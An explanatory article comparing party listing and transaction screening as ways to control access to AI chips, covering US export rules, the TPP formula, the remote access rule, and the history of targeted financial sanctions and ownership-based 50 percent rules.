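# Controlling access to AI compute: listing restricted parties or screening transactions

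## What does it mean to control access to AI compute by party or by transaction?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. A government that wants to keep certain developers from training advanced models can try to deny them those chips. It can name the developers and forbid others to deal with them, which lawyers call listing or designation. Or it can use transaction screening, which requires sellers to check what they are supplying in each deal, to whom and for what use, whether or not anyone involved is on a list. The United States uses both methods, and they fail in different ways.

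### Why the largest models need thousands of chips

Frontier training means training a model at or near the largest scale of its time. NVIDIA, the US company that designs the H100 data-centre chip, advertises a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for it, but that figure assumes the chip can skip certain zeros in the data. Without this shortcut, the peak is half as high, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a round number chosen for illustration. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 11,700 H100s running at peak speed. Real runs fall well short of the peak, and at 40 percent of it the developer would need about 29,000.

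Memory is a constraint too. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs 25 of these chips just to store it at two bytes per parameter, and training it takes several times more memory. So the chips have to work as one machine, passing data to each other over very fast links.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues for restricting advanced chips because models trained on them can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The main target is China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since October 2022 as an effort "in fits and starts" to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can get for frontier models,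 including civilian ones.

### Buying compute and renting it

A developer can buy chips and install them in its own building, or rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over a network. Cloud providers sell this kind of rental, which the industry calls "infrastructure as a service". Who owns the hardware makes little difference to the training run, but it matters a great deal in law, because export controls developed around goods that move from one place to another, and rented chips stay where they are.

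Events in the 2020s showed how much. As Washington tightened its controls on chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to an article on the new chip rules in the National Law Review (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent them in data centres next door (some of the chips were probably smuggled onward as well, the article adds). The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the same account of rented capacity in Southeast Asia. Washington's answer was the remote access rule, in force since November 19, 2026. The stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.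 ("Super intelligence" is simply the current US government term for AI, which an executive order introduced.)

### Licences and lists

An export licence is a government's permission to supply particular items to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for AI chips and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under these regulations, a seller may need a licence to export a chip from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to someone else within the same foreign country. The EAR also cover many chips made abroad with US technology.

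A licence is tied to a deal because applicants must attach a purchase order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will generally license no more than the quantity on it. Applicants must also state the combined performance of the chips. These requirements appear in the August 2026 text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations. Officials then start from a presumption that depends on the destination. Under the 2023 rule, they presumed denial for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. They presumed approval for most other places where a seller needed a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

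BIS also keeps the Entity List. Anyone who wants to supply a company on that list with items subject to the EAR needs a licence, often even for items that would otherwise need none. The restriction covers only the supply of items, so it does not freeze the company's bank accounts or stop anyone from buying its products or lending it money.

A different agency, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), runs the financial sanctions. Its main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List. When OFAC adds a person or company to it, everyone under US jurisdiction must freeze any of that party's property they hold and stop nearly all dealings with it, including services. This is called blocking, and it is a much heavier measure than the Entity List because it applies regardless of what is being supplied. A second National Law Review article, on ownership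 screening, warns exporters to analyse the two regimes separately, because the type of item, the licence requirement and any exceptions still matter under the BIS rules, while OFAC's measures treat the party itself as blocked.

### The two approaches compared

A listing restricts a party because of who it is. Officials investigate a company once on behalf of all sellers, decide that it is a threat and publish its name. A seller then only has to check whether its customer is the listed company, usually from a name, an address and perhaps a registration number.

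The method fails when the name on a deal doesn't identify the party behind it. A listed company can trade under an alias, a clerk can spell a Chinese or Russian name differently from the list, or the owners can set up a new company that officials don't yet know about. Name checks also raise false alarms when an innocent firm shares a listed firm's name. Even when the match is correct, the listing covers harmless deals with the party as well as dangerous ones.

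Under transaction screening, controls apply because of some feature of the deal, such as the chip's performance, the country it is going to, the work it will do there or the nationality of the company behind the buyer. No official has looked into the buyer beforehand, so each seller has to check its own deals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged this reliance on sellers in a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, calling corporate compliance "the keystone of effective controls". The evidence sellers need is harder to get than a buyer's name, and may include data sheets, contracts, ownership records and a credible account of what the chips are for.

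Most of the end-use rules apply when a seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, according to the National Law Review's article on the chip rules, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring signs of it.

Screening misses a deal when the buyer lies well or when the use changes after delivery. It also stops deals it should let through. One company that commented on the first chip controls, issued in October 2022, predicted that smaller firms unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and turn away legitimate trade. BIS did not accept that only a handful of experts could follow the rules, but it simplified some of the performance calculations and added five "red flags", warning signs that sellers should look for.

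Real rules mix the two. The SDN List is probably the closest to a pure control by party. The Entity List names parties and then specifies which items the controls cover. A licence for a single transaction can also require the recipient to check names. For example, one condition for chip exports to China in the Federal Register is that the recipient run rigorous know-your-customer checks, which establish who its own customers are, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

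The hardest case to classify is the headquarters test, which restricts any company that is headquartered in a restricted country or whose ultimate parent is. The test depends on a fact about the party, but nobody publishes a list of all the companies it covers. Sellers therefore have to check for each deal whether it applies, so in practice the test belongs with transaction screening.

### A worked example: 1,000 H100s for Singapore

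Suppose a US seller receives an order for 1,000 H100s from a company in Singapore that it has never dealt with.

For the name check, the seller screens the buyer, the shipping agent, the delivery address and anyone else in the deal against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the government's lists of restricted parties. If the seller finds a similar entry, it compares addresses and other details to see whether this is the same party. If it finds nothing, the name check doesn't block the sale.

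A clean result does not show who owns the buyer. According to the National Law Review's article on ownership screening, an unlisted subsidiary historically was not treated as being on the Entity List just because its parent was. OFAC does block companies that are 50 percent or more owned by blocked persons, but BIS has suspended its own 50 percent rule until January 10, 2027.

For the other kind of check, the seller begins with the goods. US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition, repeated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

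TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is the calculation D = A × B + C, which neural networks repeat many times. The industry counts it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Most chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts speeds at different precisions on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

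NVIDIA's advertised 8-bit speed for the H100 is 3,958 trillion operations per second, again with the zero-skipping shortcut. BIS does not count the shortcut, so the relevant speed is 1,979 trillion, which is 2 × 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result (2 × 494.75 × 16). A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to put a chip in the most tightly controlled class, and the H100 has more than three times that. The whole order has an "aggregate TPP" of about 15.8 million.

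The exporter next checks the destination. Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send such chips to Singapore unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the exporter has to file reports. The exporter therefore also needs to find out who controls the Singapore company and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

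The last question is what the chips will be used for. If the buyer runs a data centre, the seller has to ask who will rent them, because the seller also needs a licence to supply a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, BIS also reads an older rule to cover sales in which such a company is the indirect purchaser or will remotely use more than half of the data centre's compute.

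The outcome depends on who the buyer turns out to be:

| The Singapore buyer is... | Name check | Check of goods, destination, ownership and end use |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary of a US cloud provider | No match | No licence needed for the destination, but the exporter reports the sale; a licence is still needed if the chips will mainly serve Chinese companies |
| An independent local data centre | No match | Licence needed because of the destination, whoever the customers are |
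| A subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese AI developer | No match | Licence needed because of the destination and because of the parent's headquarters |
| A new subsidiary of a Chinese company on the Entity List | No match on its own name | Same as for the unlisted developer; the parent's listing adds nothing by itself while BIS's 50 percent rule is suspended |

The name check takes minutes and gives the same result in every row. To tell the rows apart, the seller needs information that the buyer holds and may prefer not to share, including who its shareholders are and, if it is a data centre, who its customers are and who owns them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the seller to obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes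 that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller has to clear up the doubt before shipping anything.

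## Why did financial sanctions move from checking goods and payments to blocking named parties?

Banks faced the same choice as chip sellers about twenty years earlier. Governments wanted banks to help stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and had to decide whether banks should look for dangerous goods behind payments or for the names of dangerous people. They mostly chose names. Banks had never done much checking of goods, which was the job of exporters and customs officers, so the shift in sanctions was from whole countries to named parties. When governments later considered asking banks to screen for goods as well, the banks persuaded them not to.

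### From whole countries to lists of names

An embargo forbids trade with an entire country. The UN Security Council imposed one on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A bank's check is crude but simple: it looks at whether a payment goes to the country or comes from it. But an embargo hurts everyone who lives there, and the suffering of Iraqi civilians in the 1990s led diplomats to favour "targeted" sanctions, which single out leaders, armed groups and the companies that serve them.

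An early example is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1267* (1999). The Council wanted the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, to hand over Osama bin Laden, whom US prosecutors had indicted over the 1998 bombings of two American embassies. From November 14, 1999, every state had to freeze the funds of the Taliban and any business they owned or controlled, and turn away Taliban aircraft. These measures applied to funds and aircraft "as designated by the Committee". A committee of Council members had to identify them, so a bank in Frankfurt did not have to work out for itself what the Taliban owned. Later resolutions extended the freeze to al-Qaeda and gathered the names into a consolidated list, which is also used for travel bans and an arms embargo, as Jordan's Anti-Money Laundering Unit explains in *An Overview of Security Council Resolutions*.

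After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which told states to freeze the funds of anyone who commits or supports terrorism. There was no UN list this time, so each government had to draw up its own.

The Council took a different approach to weapons in Resolution 1540, of April 2004, which forbids activities without naming any parties. It requires every state to ban private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw the financing of such efforts. It also calls for controls on "providing funds and services" for exports that would contribute to proliferation, meaning the spread of these weapons and of the missiles that carry them. Each government has to work out how to detect the forbidden activities.

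Two years later the Council went back to naming the parties to be sanctioned. Resolution 1718 followed North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, and Resolution 1737 followed Iran's refusal to stop enriching uranium. Both banned the supply of certain goods and ordered states to freeze the assets of particular people and companies. Banks now had lists of names for these two weapons programmes, but for all others they had at most the rules their own governments had adopted to implement Resolution 1540.

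### Executive Order 13382

American officials could name proliferators well before this, but naming them did limited damage. A 1994 executive order let the Secretary of State bar a foreign company from US government contracts and aid and ban imports of its products, as OFAC's director, Robert Werner, testified in *House Financial Services Committee Hearing* (2006). These penalties generally ran for a fixed period, according to the Arms Control Association's *United States Eyes Proliferators' Assets*. They did not stop the company from paying its suppliers in dollars through a New York bank.

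President George W. Bush closed that gap in June 2005. *Executive Order 13382* (2005), in the Federal Register, blocks the property of eight organisations named in its annex and lets officials add others. The Secretary of State or the Secretary of the Treasury, after consulting other agencies, can list:

- foreign persons whose activities have materially contributed to proliferation, or risk doing so;
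- anyone who has given financial, material, technological or other support to such activities or to a blocked party, or has supplied goods or services in support of them;
- anyone whom a blocked party owns or controls, or who acts on its behalf.

Under the order, officials decide whether to list a party by judging its conduct, including any supply of goods. Banks then have to recognise the listed name. The order requires no advance warning of a listing, on the ground that a party with notice could move its money instantly.

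According to Werner, OFAC had about 125 staff running around 30 sanctions programmes. To list each target, investigators followed up leads, assembled a file of evidence, cleared it with other agencies and announced the result. By February 2006 OFAC had added ten names to the original eight (three in North Korea, four in Iran and one in Syria). All ten belonged to or acted for organisations already on the list. Eight were North Korean subsidiaries. The other two, Novin and Mesbah, were Tehran companies linked to Iran's atomic energy organisation. Novin had moved millions of dollars for it, and Mesbah was a front that bought equipment for a heavy-water project.

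Werner called these "derivative designations" and told Congress that one-off listings achieve little without follow-up. The system's designers therefore expected to have to pursue front companies one at a time. Werner also hoped other countries would copy the programme to carry out Resolution 1540.

### What a bank can see of a shipment

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against financial crime, considered whether they should copy it. FATF first studied how weapons buyers pay, and published the results as the *Proliferation Financing Report* (2008).

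Suppose a trading company in Dubai buys two vacuum pumps from a manufacturer in Germany. If the companies trust each other, they will probably use an open account, in which the manufacturer ships the pumps, sends the paperwork straight to the buyer and waits for a bank transfer. The banks see two names and a sum of money. The FATF cited an International Chamber of Commerce estimate that about 80 percent of world trade took place without methods that send trade documents through banks.

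If the companies don't trust each other, they may use a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents certain documents. The banks then see an invoice, a transport document, and perhaps an inspection certificate, but they only check that these match the terms of the credit. Under the rules of the trade, banks deal with documents and not with goods, so neither bank inspects the shipment.

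Two years later, *Combating Proliferation Financing* (2010), a report by an FATF project team, concluded from this that banks had little ability to run controls based on activity, because they lack technical expertise, their information is limited and they can't verify it, proliferation has no distinctive financial pattern, and each bank sees only part of a trade.

Recognizing the goods takes expertise because most of them are ordinary. Pumps, filters, condensers, machine tools and high-speed cameras all appear in the FATF's 2008 list of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Many count as dual-use only if they meet a very precise performance specification. A computer searching payment messages for the word "pump" would stop many civilian shipments, such as pumps for swimming pools.

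Specialists also struggle to tell whether a good is controlled. In one Dutch case, prosecutors pursued a producer for exporting carbon fibre to an Asian country without a licence. They dropped the case after an expert testified that the producer's own processing had removed the properties that made the fibre a controlled good, something a clerk could not have determined from an invoice.

A buyer can lie in the documents. In 1998 and 1999 a man in the Swedish town of Halmstad bought two thyratrons (high-power electrical switches, which need an export licence) and sent one to Iran through a pizzeria. He had forged a statement about who would use it and told the supplier that it was for a degree project at a Swedish university. A bank looking only at the payment would have seen a modest sum, 22,000 kronor, going to an equipment company.

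The missing pattern matters because banks look for money laundering by spotting patterns. Launderers have to disguise the proceeds of crime, and banks have learned from many past cases what that tends to look like. A weapons programme may be spending legal government money, and it makes far fewer payments than criminals do. The FATF collected 18 case studies in 2008 and conceded that the telling features had come to light only in later investigations. At the time, those features would not have given a bank a meaningful reason to report anything. One organisation that the project team consulted wanted the definition of proliferation financing to include a warning that it "may not be readily distinguished from normal, legitimate transactions".

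A bank may also see only part of a deal. One American case involved back-to-back letters of credit. The real buyer's bank opened the first in favour of a front company, which used it to obtain a second from another bank in favour of the real supplier. When the papers came through, the front company altered the shipping instructions. Such an arrangement can keep the buyer's bank from learning who made the goods and the manufacturer from learning who will end up with them. The FATF found that even within a single bank, there may be no one who looks at every part of a deal.

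The 2010 project team concluded that banks should not screen transactions against lists of goods. Many of the organisations it consulted wanted stronger wording, such as "must not". The team allowed one exception, for urgent cases where officials could describe a specific high-risk item well enough for banks to recognise it.

### Why names suited the banks

Banks already had software that compared the parties to a payment with sanctions lists in real time, so adding the names of weapons proliferators was easy. When a name matched, the law required the bank to freeze the account or refuse the payment, which protected the bank from being sued by the customer. The project team called this kind of information "actionable". A bank can act much less readily on a suspicion that a pump is meant for a weapons program.

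Lists also suited governments. Criminal cases over proliferation financing were so hard to prove that only one member of the project team could report a successful prosecution. A listing can usually rest on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and it can draw on intelligence that officials would never show a bank. Listing also works in countries without export controls, where a bank has no licensing office to ask about goods. By the team's count, only about 80 of 192 countries had export controls at the time.

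Another argument for blocking named parties was that proliferators need banks more than terrorists do, so losing access should hurt them more. Terrorists can get by on couriers and informal networks, but a company that tries to buy industrial equipment with cash looks suspicious. The FATF reported that, in the United States' experience, several listed organisations had to switch to slower and costlier ways of doing business.

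The practical limits on banks seem real, and the 2008 cases support this. But banks also had their own reason to prefer lists, since a list limits what they can be blamed for, while a duty to judge goods has no obvious limit. Every organisation that commented on targeted sanctions favoured lists. Nobody had run goods screening and name screening side by side to see which caught more. The team said that research on the value of these sanctions was limited and that it could not rigorously assess the cost-effectiveness of any of the measures.

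However, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit reviewed suspicious activity reports that American banks had filed between 2004 and 2008 and that might have been related to weapons proliferation. In 90.3 percent of them, the bank's account of its suspicions did not mention OFAC's SDN List. Bank staff were apparently noticing, or thought they were noticing, warning signs other than a match with the list. The study did not establish how many of their suspicions were right. Another country told the project team that its banks' reports had led to very few inquiries and that none of the suspicions had proved correct. At most, this evidence suggests that bank staff sometimes spot odd deals, at an unknown rate of error.

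### What the FATF conceded about lists

The project team acknowledged that name screening misses new names and unlisted front companies. Publishing a name also alerts the target that the authorities have found it. Officials who know about a front company must weigh the disruption a listing would cause against the chance that the company will reappear in a form they don't know about.

A company that uses odd payment arrangements to hide may attract attention, but it also becomes harder to trace. Some members of the team had seen sanctions and reporting duties push payments out of the banking system, which made customs investigators' work harder.

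Lists have other problems too. Courts had begun to overturn or question asset freezes, which is a problem when the evidence is secret. Some members also complained that banks tend to treat any list as a ban. Britain, for instance, advised extra care with more than 100 listed organisations connected with Iran but did not prohibit business with them. The team wanted governments to attach clear instructions to such lists, partly because banks that feel at risk may drop whole classes of customer.

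The team's best suggestion for catching companies that were not on any list was to review accounts after the event, looking for several warning signs together. But it added that banks would need guidance on which entities to look for, so this method also depended on names.

Canada had gone further than most countries in collecting transaction reports. Its financial intelligence unit received a report of every international transfer of 10,000 Canadian dollars or more. The unit could not read all the reports and did not try to. Analysts who already had a suspect searched them for that party's transfers and for links to others, so the reports helped to find further suspects but did not identify the first one.

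The team generally thought that financial measures should supplement export controls and could not replace them. Exporters would keep checking goods, because they know their own products, and banks would check names. One argument for this division was that banks forced to judge goods might demand an official letter clearing every deal, which would overwhelm licensing offices with questions about harmless shipments.

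### Recommendation 7 and its critics

The FATF wrote this preference into its standards in 2012. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze, without delay, the assets of parties listed under the Security Council's resolutions on proliferation. It does not require banks to look for proliferation in general. In October 2020 the FATF added a duty for countries, banks and certain other businesses to assess their "proliferation financing risk", but it defined that risk only as the chance that someone will breach, fail to apply or evade the sanctions in Recommendation 7.

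In *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Darya Dolzikova and Emil Dall welcomed the new duty but thought its scope too small. They argued that since 2012 proliferators had learned to hide behind front companies, middlemen and misleading paperwork. The Security Council had responded with broad bans on activities, including most trade with North Korea, because the profits could pay for weapons. A bank or government that assessed only its exposure to listed parties could overlook much of this. They also worried that a minimal requirement would discourage more ambitious assessments. The United States, Latvia, Namibia and Gibraltar had already assessed their risks without being told to, and some of these assessments covered more than the evasion of sanctions on listed parties.

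The FATF's definition includes evasion, so it covers a front company that secretly acts for a listed party. The disagreement is about deals in which the link to a listed party is missing or nobody can show it. For example, wigs and false eyelashes made up nearly 60 percent of North Korea's exports to one neighbouring country in the first half of 2024, according to the FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). UN sanctions do not forbid anyone to buy them, but the North Korean trading companies that make the wigs answer to organisations on the UN list, and the money may end up in the weapons programme. Checking the goods and the seller's name would not reveal the problem, because the buyer would also need to know who the seller answers to.

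Some of the Council's activity-based rules seem to have had an effect. The Council told states to close the offices of North Korean banks and expel their representatives, including those not on any list. The FATF reported that the number of countries hosting North Korean bankers fell from 14 in 2016 to four, partly because governments enforced the sanctions and partly because North Korea withdrew people. More than 50 of the bankers were still working abroad in mid-2024.

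The FATF (2025) announced in June 2025 that only 16 percent of the countries assessed apply the sanctions in Recommendation 7 with high or substantial effectiveness. According to the full report, 45 percent of the FATF's own 38 members reached that level, compared with 10 percent of the 156 countries that belong only to its regional sister bodies. On a separate test of whether countries have the right laws, 13 percent complied fully and 46 percent complied partially or not at all.

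These figures suggest that lists take work to enforce. A country still needs a law that makes the UN's names binding at once, and supervisors who check whether banks are using them. The figures don't show that lists are worse than goods checks, since nobody has graded countries on goods checks.

Lists of named parties also have to be kept up to date. By June 2025 the UN Security Council had added nobody to its North Korea list for almost a decade, and the panel of experts that used to report on evasion had been gone for a year. North Korean hackers had just stolen $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit. Recommendation 7 then covered only North Korea, because the UN's asset freezes on Iran had lapsed in October 2023. Britain, France and Germany brought the Iran measures back in September 2025, though Russia and China dispute that they are in force. OFAC's method in 2005 was to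 keep adding subsidiaries and fronts as it found them, but the Security Council can't easily do the same because its permanent members have to agree.

### Russia and the return of goods

The United States partly returned to checking goods in December 2023 to try to stop Russia from buying equipment for its war in Ukraine. Russia was buying much of it through companies in third countries that were not on any sanctions list. Under Executive Order 14114, foreign banks could lose their accounts at American banks, or be blocked themselves, if they handled significant transactions involving Russia's military industry.

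A bank risked penalties under the order if it served parties that the United States had blocked for working in certain sectors, such as defence or technology. It also risked penalties if it helped supply Russia with particular items, even if no party to the deal was blocked. The Treasury published a list of categories for these items, which included certain machine tools, bearings, electronic test equipment and optical systems.

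This is close to the job that the FATF thought banks couldn't do. The Treasury's list was far shorter than a full export control list, so it was closer to the exception for specific high-risk goods, but "bearings" is still a broad category. A cautious bank could ask its customers for more paperwork or avoid trade with Russia. The threat could work without banks gaining engineering expertise, as long as they feared losing access to dollars.

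In June 2024 the Treasury widened the measure by redefining Russia's military industry to cover everyone blocked under its main Russia sanctions order, including some of the country's largest banks. A foreign bank could again apply much of the rule by matching names, although the list of goods stayed in place.

### Which of the four reasons apply to a cloud provider?

A company that rents out computing power is in a different position from a bank, which changes the case for blocking named parties rather than checking goods.

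Cloud providers mostly don't share the banks' lack of expertise. A provider chose the chips, runs them and bills for them by the hour. It also has to understand only one kind of product, whose performance the TPP formula reduces to a single number. A bank would need to tell harmless pumps from dangerous ones, and make similar judgments across hundreds of control-list entries.

Screening compute use only partly avoids the problem with documents. The provider can measure how much compute a customer has used without relying on invoices. But it still depends on the customer to state its name, its owners and its reasons for wanting the chips, and the man with the pizzeria could have supplied those details too.

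The provider has an advantage in spotting patterns that banks never had, because few customers ever ask for as many linked chips for as long as a frontier training run requires. So the provider can probably narrow its attention to a short list of accounts. But it can't tell from the workload alone whether an account is forbidden, since a run by a restricted developer may look just like a run by a permitted one. The rule depends on who is behind the work, so the provider, like a bank, needs a name and some knowledge of ownership.

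Of these problems, the one that applies most closely to AI compute is that each company sees only part of a customer's activity. A developer can rent from several providers or go through a reseller, and each company will see only its own share. Splitting the work is harder for a developer than for a buyer of goods, though, which helps providers. A buyer of pumps can spread its orders over ten suppliers and lose very little, but a developer that spreads one training run over ten data centres has to pass data between them over links much slower than those inside a single data centre.

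## How does a listing reach companies that are not named?

OFAC's staff can add subsidiaries and front companies to the SDN List as they find them, but an owner can register a new company much faster than officials can investigate it. So governments also declare that a listing covers any company in which the listed party holds a large enough stake, even if the company is not named. Banks and sellers then have to identify those companies themselves.

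### OFAC's 50 percent rule

OFAC's version of the shortcut comes from how American sanctions treat property. Blocking freezes all property in which the listed party has an "interest", and OFAC reads that word to include indirect, future and contingent interests. For companies with several shareholders, this raises the question of whether a blocked person who owns, say, a tenth of a factory has an interest in its lathes.

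In February 2008, according to the law firm White & Case, OFAC set the ownership threshold at 50 percent. If a blocked person owns at least that share of a company, directly or indirectly, OFAC presumes that the person has an interest in everything the company has, so the company also counts as blocked. OFAC doesn't have to investigate the company or even know that it exists.

At first OFAC looked at each owner separately. It told people who asked that a company was not automatically blocked if no single blocked owner held at least half of it, even if several together did. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014) reversed this on August 13. Since then OFAC has added together the stakes of all blocked owners, whether or not they cooperate.

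### Working out the stakes

Suppose two blocked people own 30 percent and 20 percent of a company. The company counts as blocked because their combined share reaches the 50 percent threshold. Before August 2014, it would not have counted as blocked.

Chains of companies are less intuitive. Say a blocked owner holds 50 percent of Company X, and X holds 50 percent of Company Y. Multiplying the stakes gives the owner a quarter of Y:

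0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

But OFAC doesn't multiply the ownership shares. In its published FAQs, it works through this same chain and treats Y as blocked. X is blocked because of its owner, and X's half of Y is enough to block Y too.

Suppose instead that the blocked owner holds only 25 percent of X, and X owns all of Y. The multiplied stake is again a quarter (0.25 × 1 = 0.25), but this time neither company is blocked. The owner holds less than half of X, so X's shares in Y don't count. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains that OFAC disregards the holdings of a company that is less than half owned by blocked persons, and doesn't attribute a portion of them to the blocked minority owners. The same is true when there are several companies in the middle. In an example from the National Law Review, a blocked person owns 25 percent of Company A and 25 percent of Company B. Under the rule, he has no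 indirect stake in Company C, however much of C the two companies own.

A clerk or a computer can apply the test by repeating one check. The group starts with the listed parties. Any other company joins if the shares that group members hold in it directly add up to at least 50 percent. The clerk or computer then repeats the check with the larger group, and stops when a round adds no new companies.

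| Who owns what | Blocked owners' stake in the last company, after multiplying | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocked owners hold 30% and 20% of X | 50% | Yes |
| A blocked owner holds 50% of X, and X holds 50% of Y | 25% | Yes |
| A blocked owner holds 25% of X, and X holds all of Y | 25% | No |
| A blocked owner holds 50% of X and 25% of Y, and X holds another 25% of Y | 37.5% | Yes |
| A blocked owner holds 49% of X, and X holds all of Y | 49% | No |
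| A blocked owner holds 50% of the first of five companies, and each holds 50% of the next | About 3% | Yes |

The rule can therefore reach a company in which the listed party's economic share is about 3 percent and miss one in which it is 49 percent. The rule makes more sense as a rough measure of influence than of economic interest, because an owner with half the votes in X can usually block actions it dislikes, and X has the same power over Y.

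### The Entity List before September 2025

The Entity List dates from 1997 and for most of its history had nothing like this. BIS applied what it called a "legally distinct" standard. A listing covered the named company and any part of it in the same country that was not a separate legal entity, such as a branch trading under another name. A subsidiary that was a separate legal entity could keep buying unless BIS listed it too.

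The standard usually did not cover a listed company's offices abroad either. If BIS had listed a company under China, a seller could supply that company's sales office in Malaysia, unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

BIS also restricts exports to certain people on OFAC's SDN List, and in 2024 it told exporters that the legally distinct standard applied to those restrictions too. So a subsidiary could be blocked under OFAC's rule but unrestricted under BIS's. This mattered most in deals with no American party. OFAC often has no jurisdiction over such deals, but the EAR still apply if the goods are subject to them.

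Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, gives an idea of the gap. BIS had already listed many of its subsidiaries by name. The Wire China, a news magazine, nevertheless reported that 131 majority-owned Huawei subsidiaries were still outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025. Another case is Harxon, a Chinese satellite communications company. BIS listed its majority owner, Beijing BDStar Navigation, in May 2024 over the balloon that had crossed the United States the year before, but the listing did not extend to Harxon. According to Sayari's *BIS50* (2025), Harxon has made more than 60 shipments of high-priority goods to Russian buyers since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. (Sayari sells corporate ownership data.)

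BIS could only list such subsidiaries one at a time. In a webinar hosted by the data company Kharon (2025), Matt Axelrod, who used to run export enforcement at BIS, called the lack of a 50 percent rule frustrating because a listed company could so easily set up a different subsidiary.

### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS replaced the old standard with its own 50 percent rule, known as the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they held 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together (Federal Register, 2025). It applied to the Entity List, a separate list of military end users, and people blocked under certain OFAC programmes.

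BIS calculated ownership the same way as OFAC, except that it added up stakes across all three groups. If an Entity List party holds 30 percent of a company and a party blocked under one of those programmes holds 20 percent, BIS's rule would cover the company but OFAC's would not, because OFAC counts only the blocked party's 20 percent.

Entity List entries differ in which items need a licence and in how officials judge applications. For a company with several listed owners, BIS chose to apply the strictest of the owners' terms. In BIS's example, Company A needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and officials presume denial. Company B needs one only for items on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of more sensitive goods, and officials decide case by case. If A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent, C gets A's terms. It would get the same terms if A held 15 percent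 and B held 35. If C owns half of Company D, D also gets A's terms.

The same principle applies to goods made abroad. Some Entity List entries carry a footnote that extends US controls to certain foreign products made with American technology. If listed owners together hold at least 50 percent of a company, and at least one of them has such a footnote, the extended controls apply to that company too. This matters for AI chips because factories outside the United States make most of the advanced ones.

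The rule extends a listing from an owner to its subsidiaries but not from a subsidiary to its owner, according to a summary of BIS's guidance by the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). Listing a subsidiary therefore does not restrict its parent or a sister company under the same unlisted parent. The rule does not cover American companies, even if a listed party owns them. It also does not cover subsidiaries of companies that appear only on certain other lists, such as the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

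Within those limits, the rule requires a seller to get a licence if the final buyer, the purchasing agent or the freight forwarder is a covered subsidiary.

BIS lets a subsidiary ask for an exemption if there is no significant risk that it will pass goods to its listed owner. But exemptions may be hard to get, because the interagency committee that runs the Entity List must vote unanimously to change an existing entry, though it can add a name by majority vote.

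### What a seller has to find out

The Affiliates Rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to BIS's guidance for exporters. It applies when an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer but doesn't know how much. The exporter must find out the percentage. If it can't, it must apply for a licence under the requirements that apply to the listed owner, unless one of the few licence exceptions is available. The application must name the listed owner and explain how the exporter tried to find the figure and why it failed. If BIS then determines that the stake is below half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is needed.

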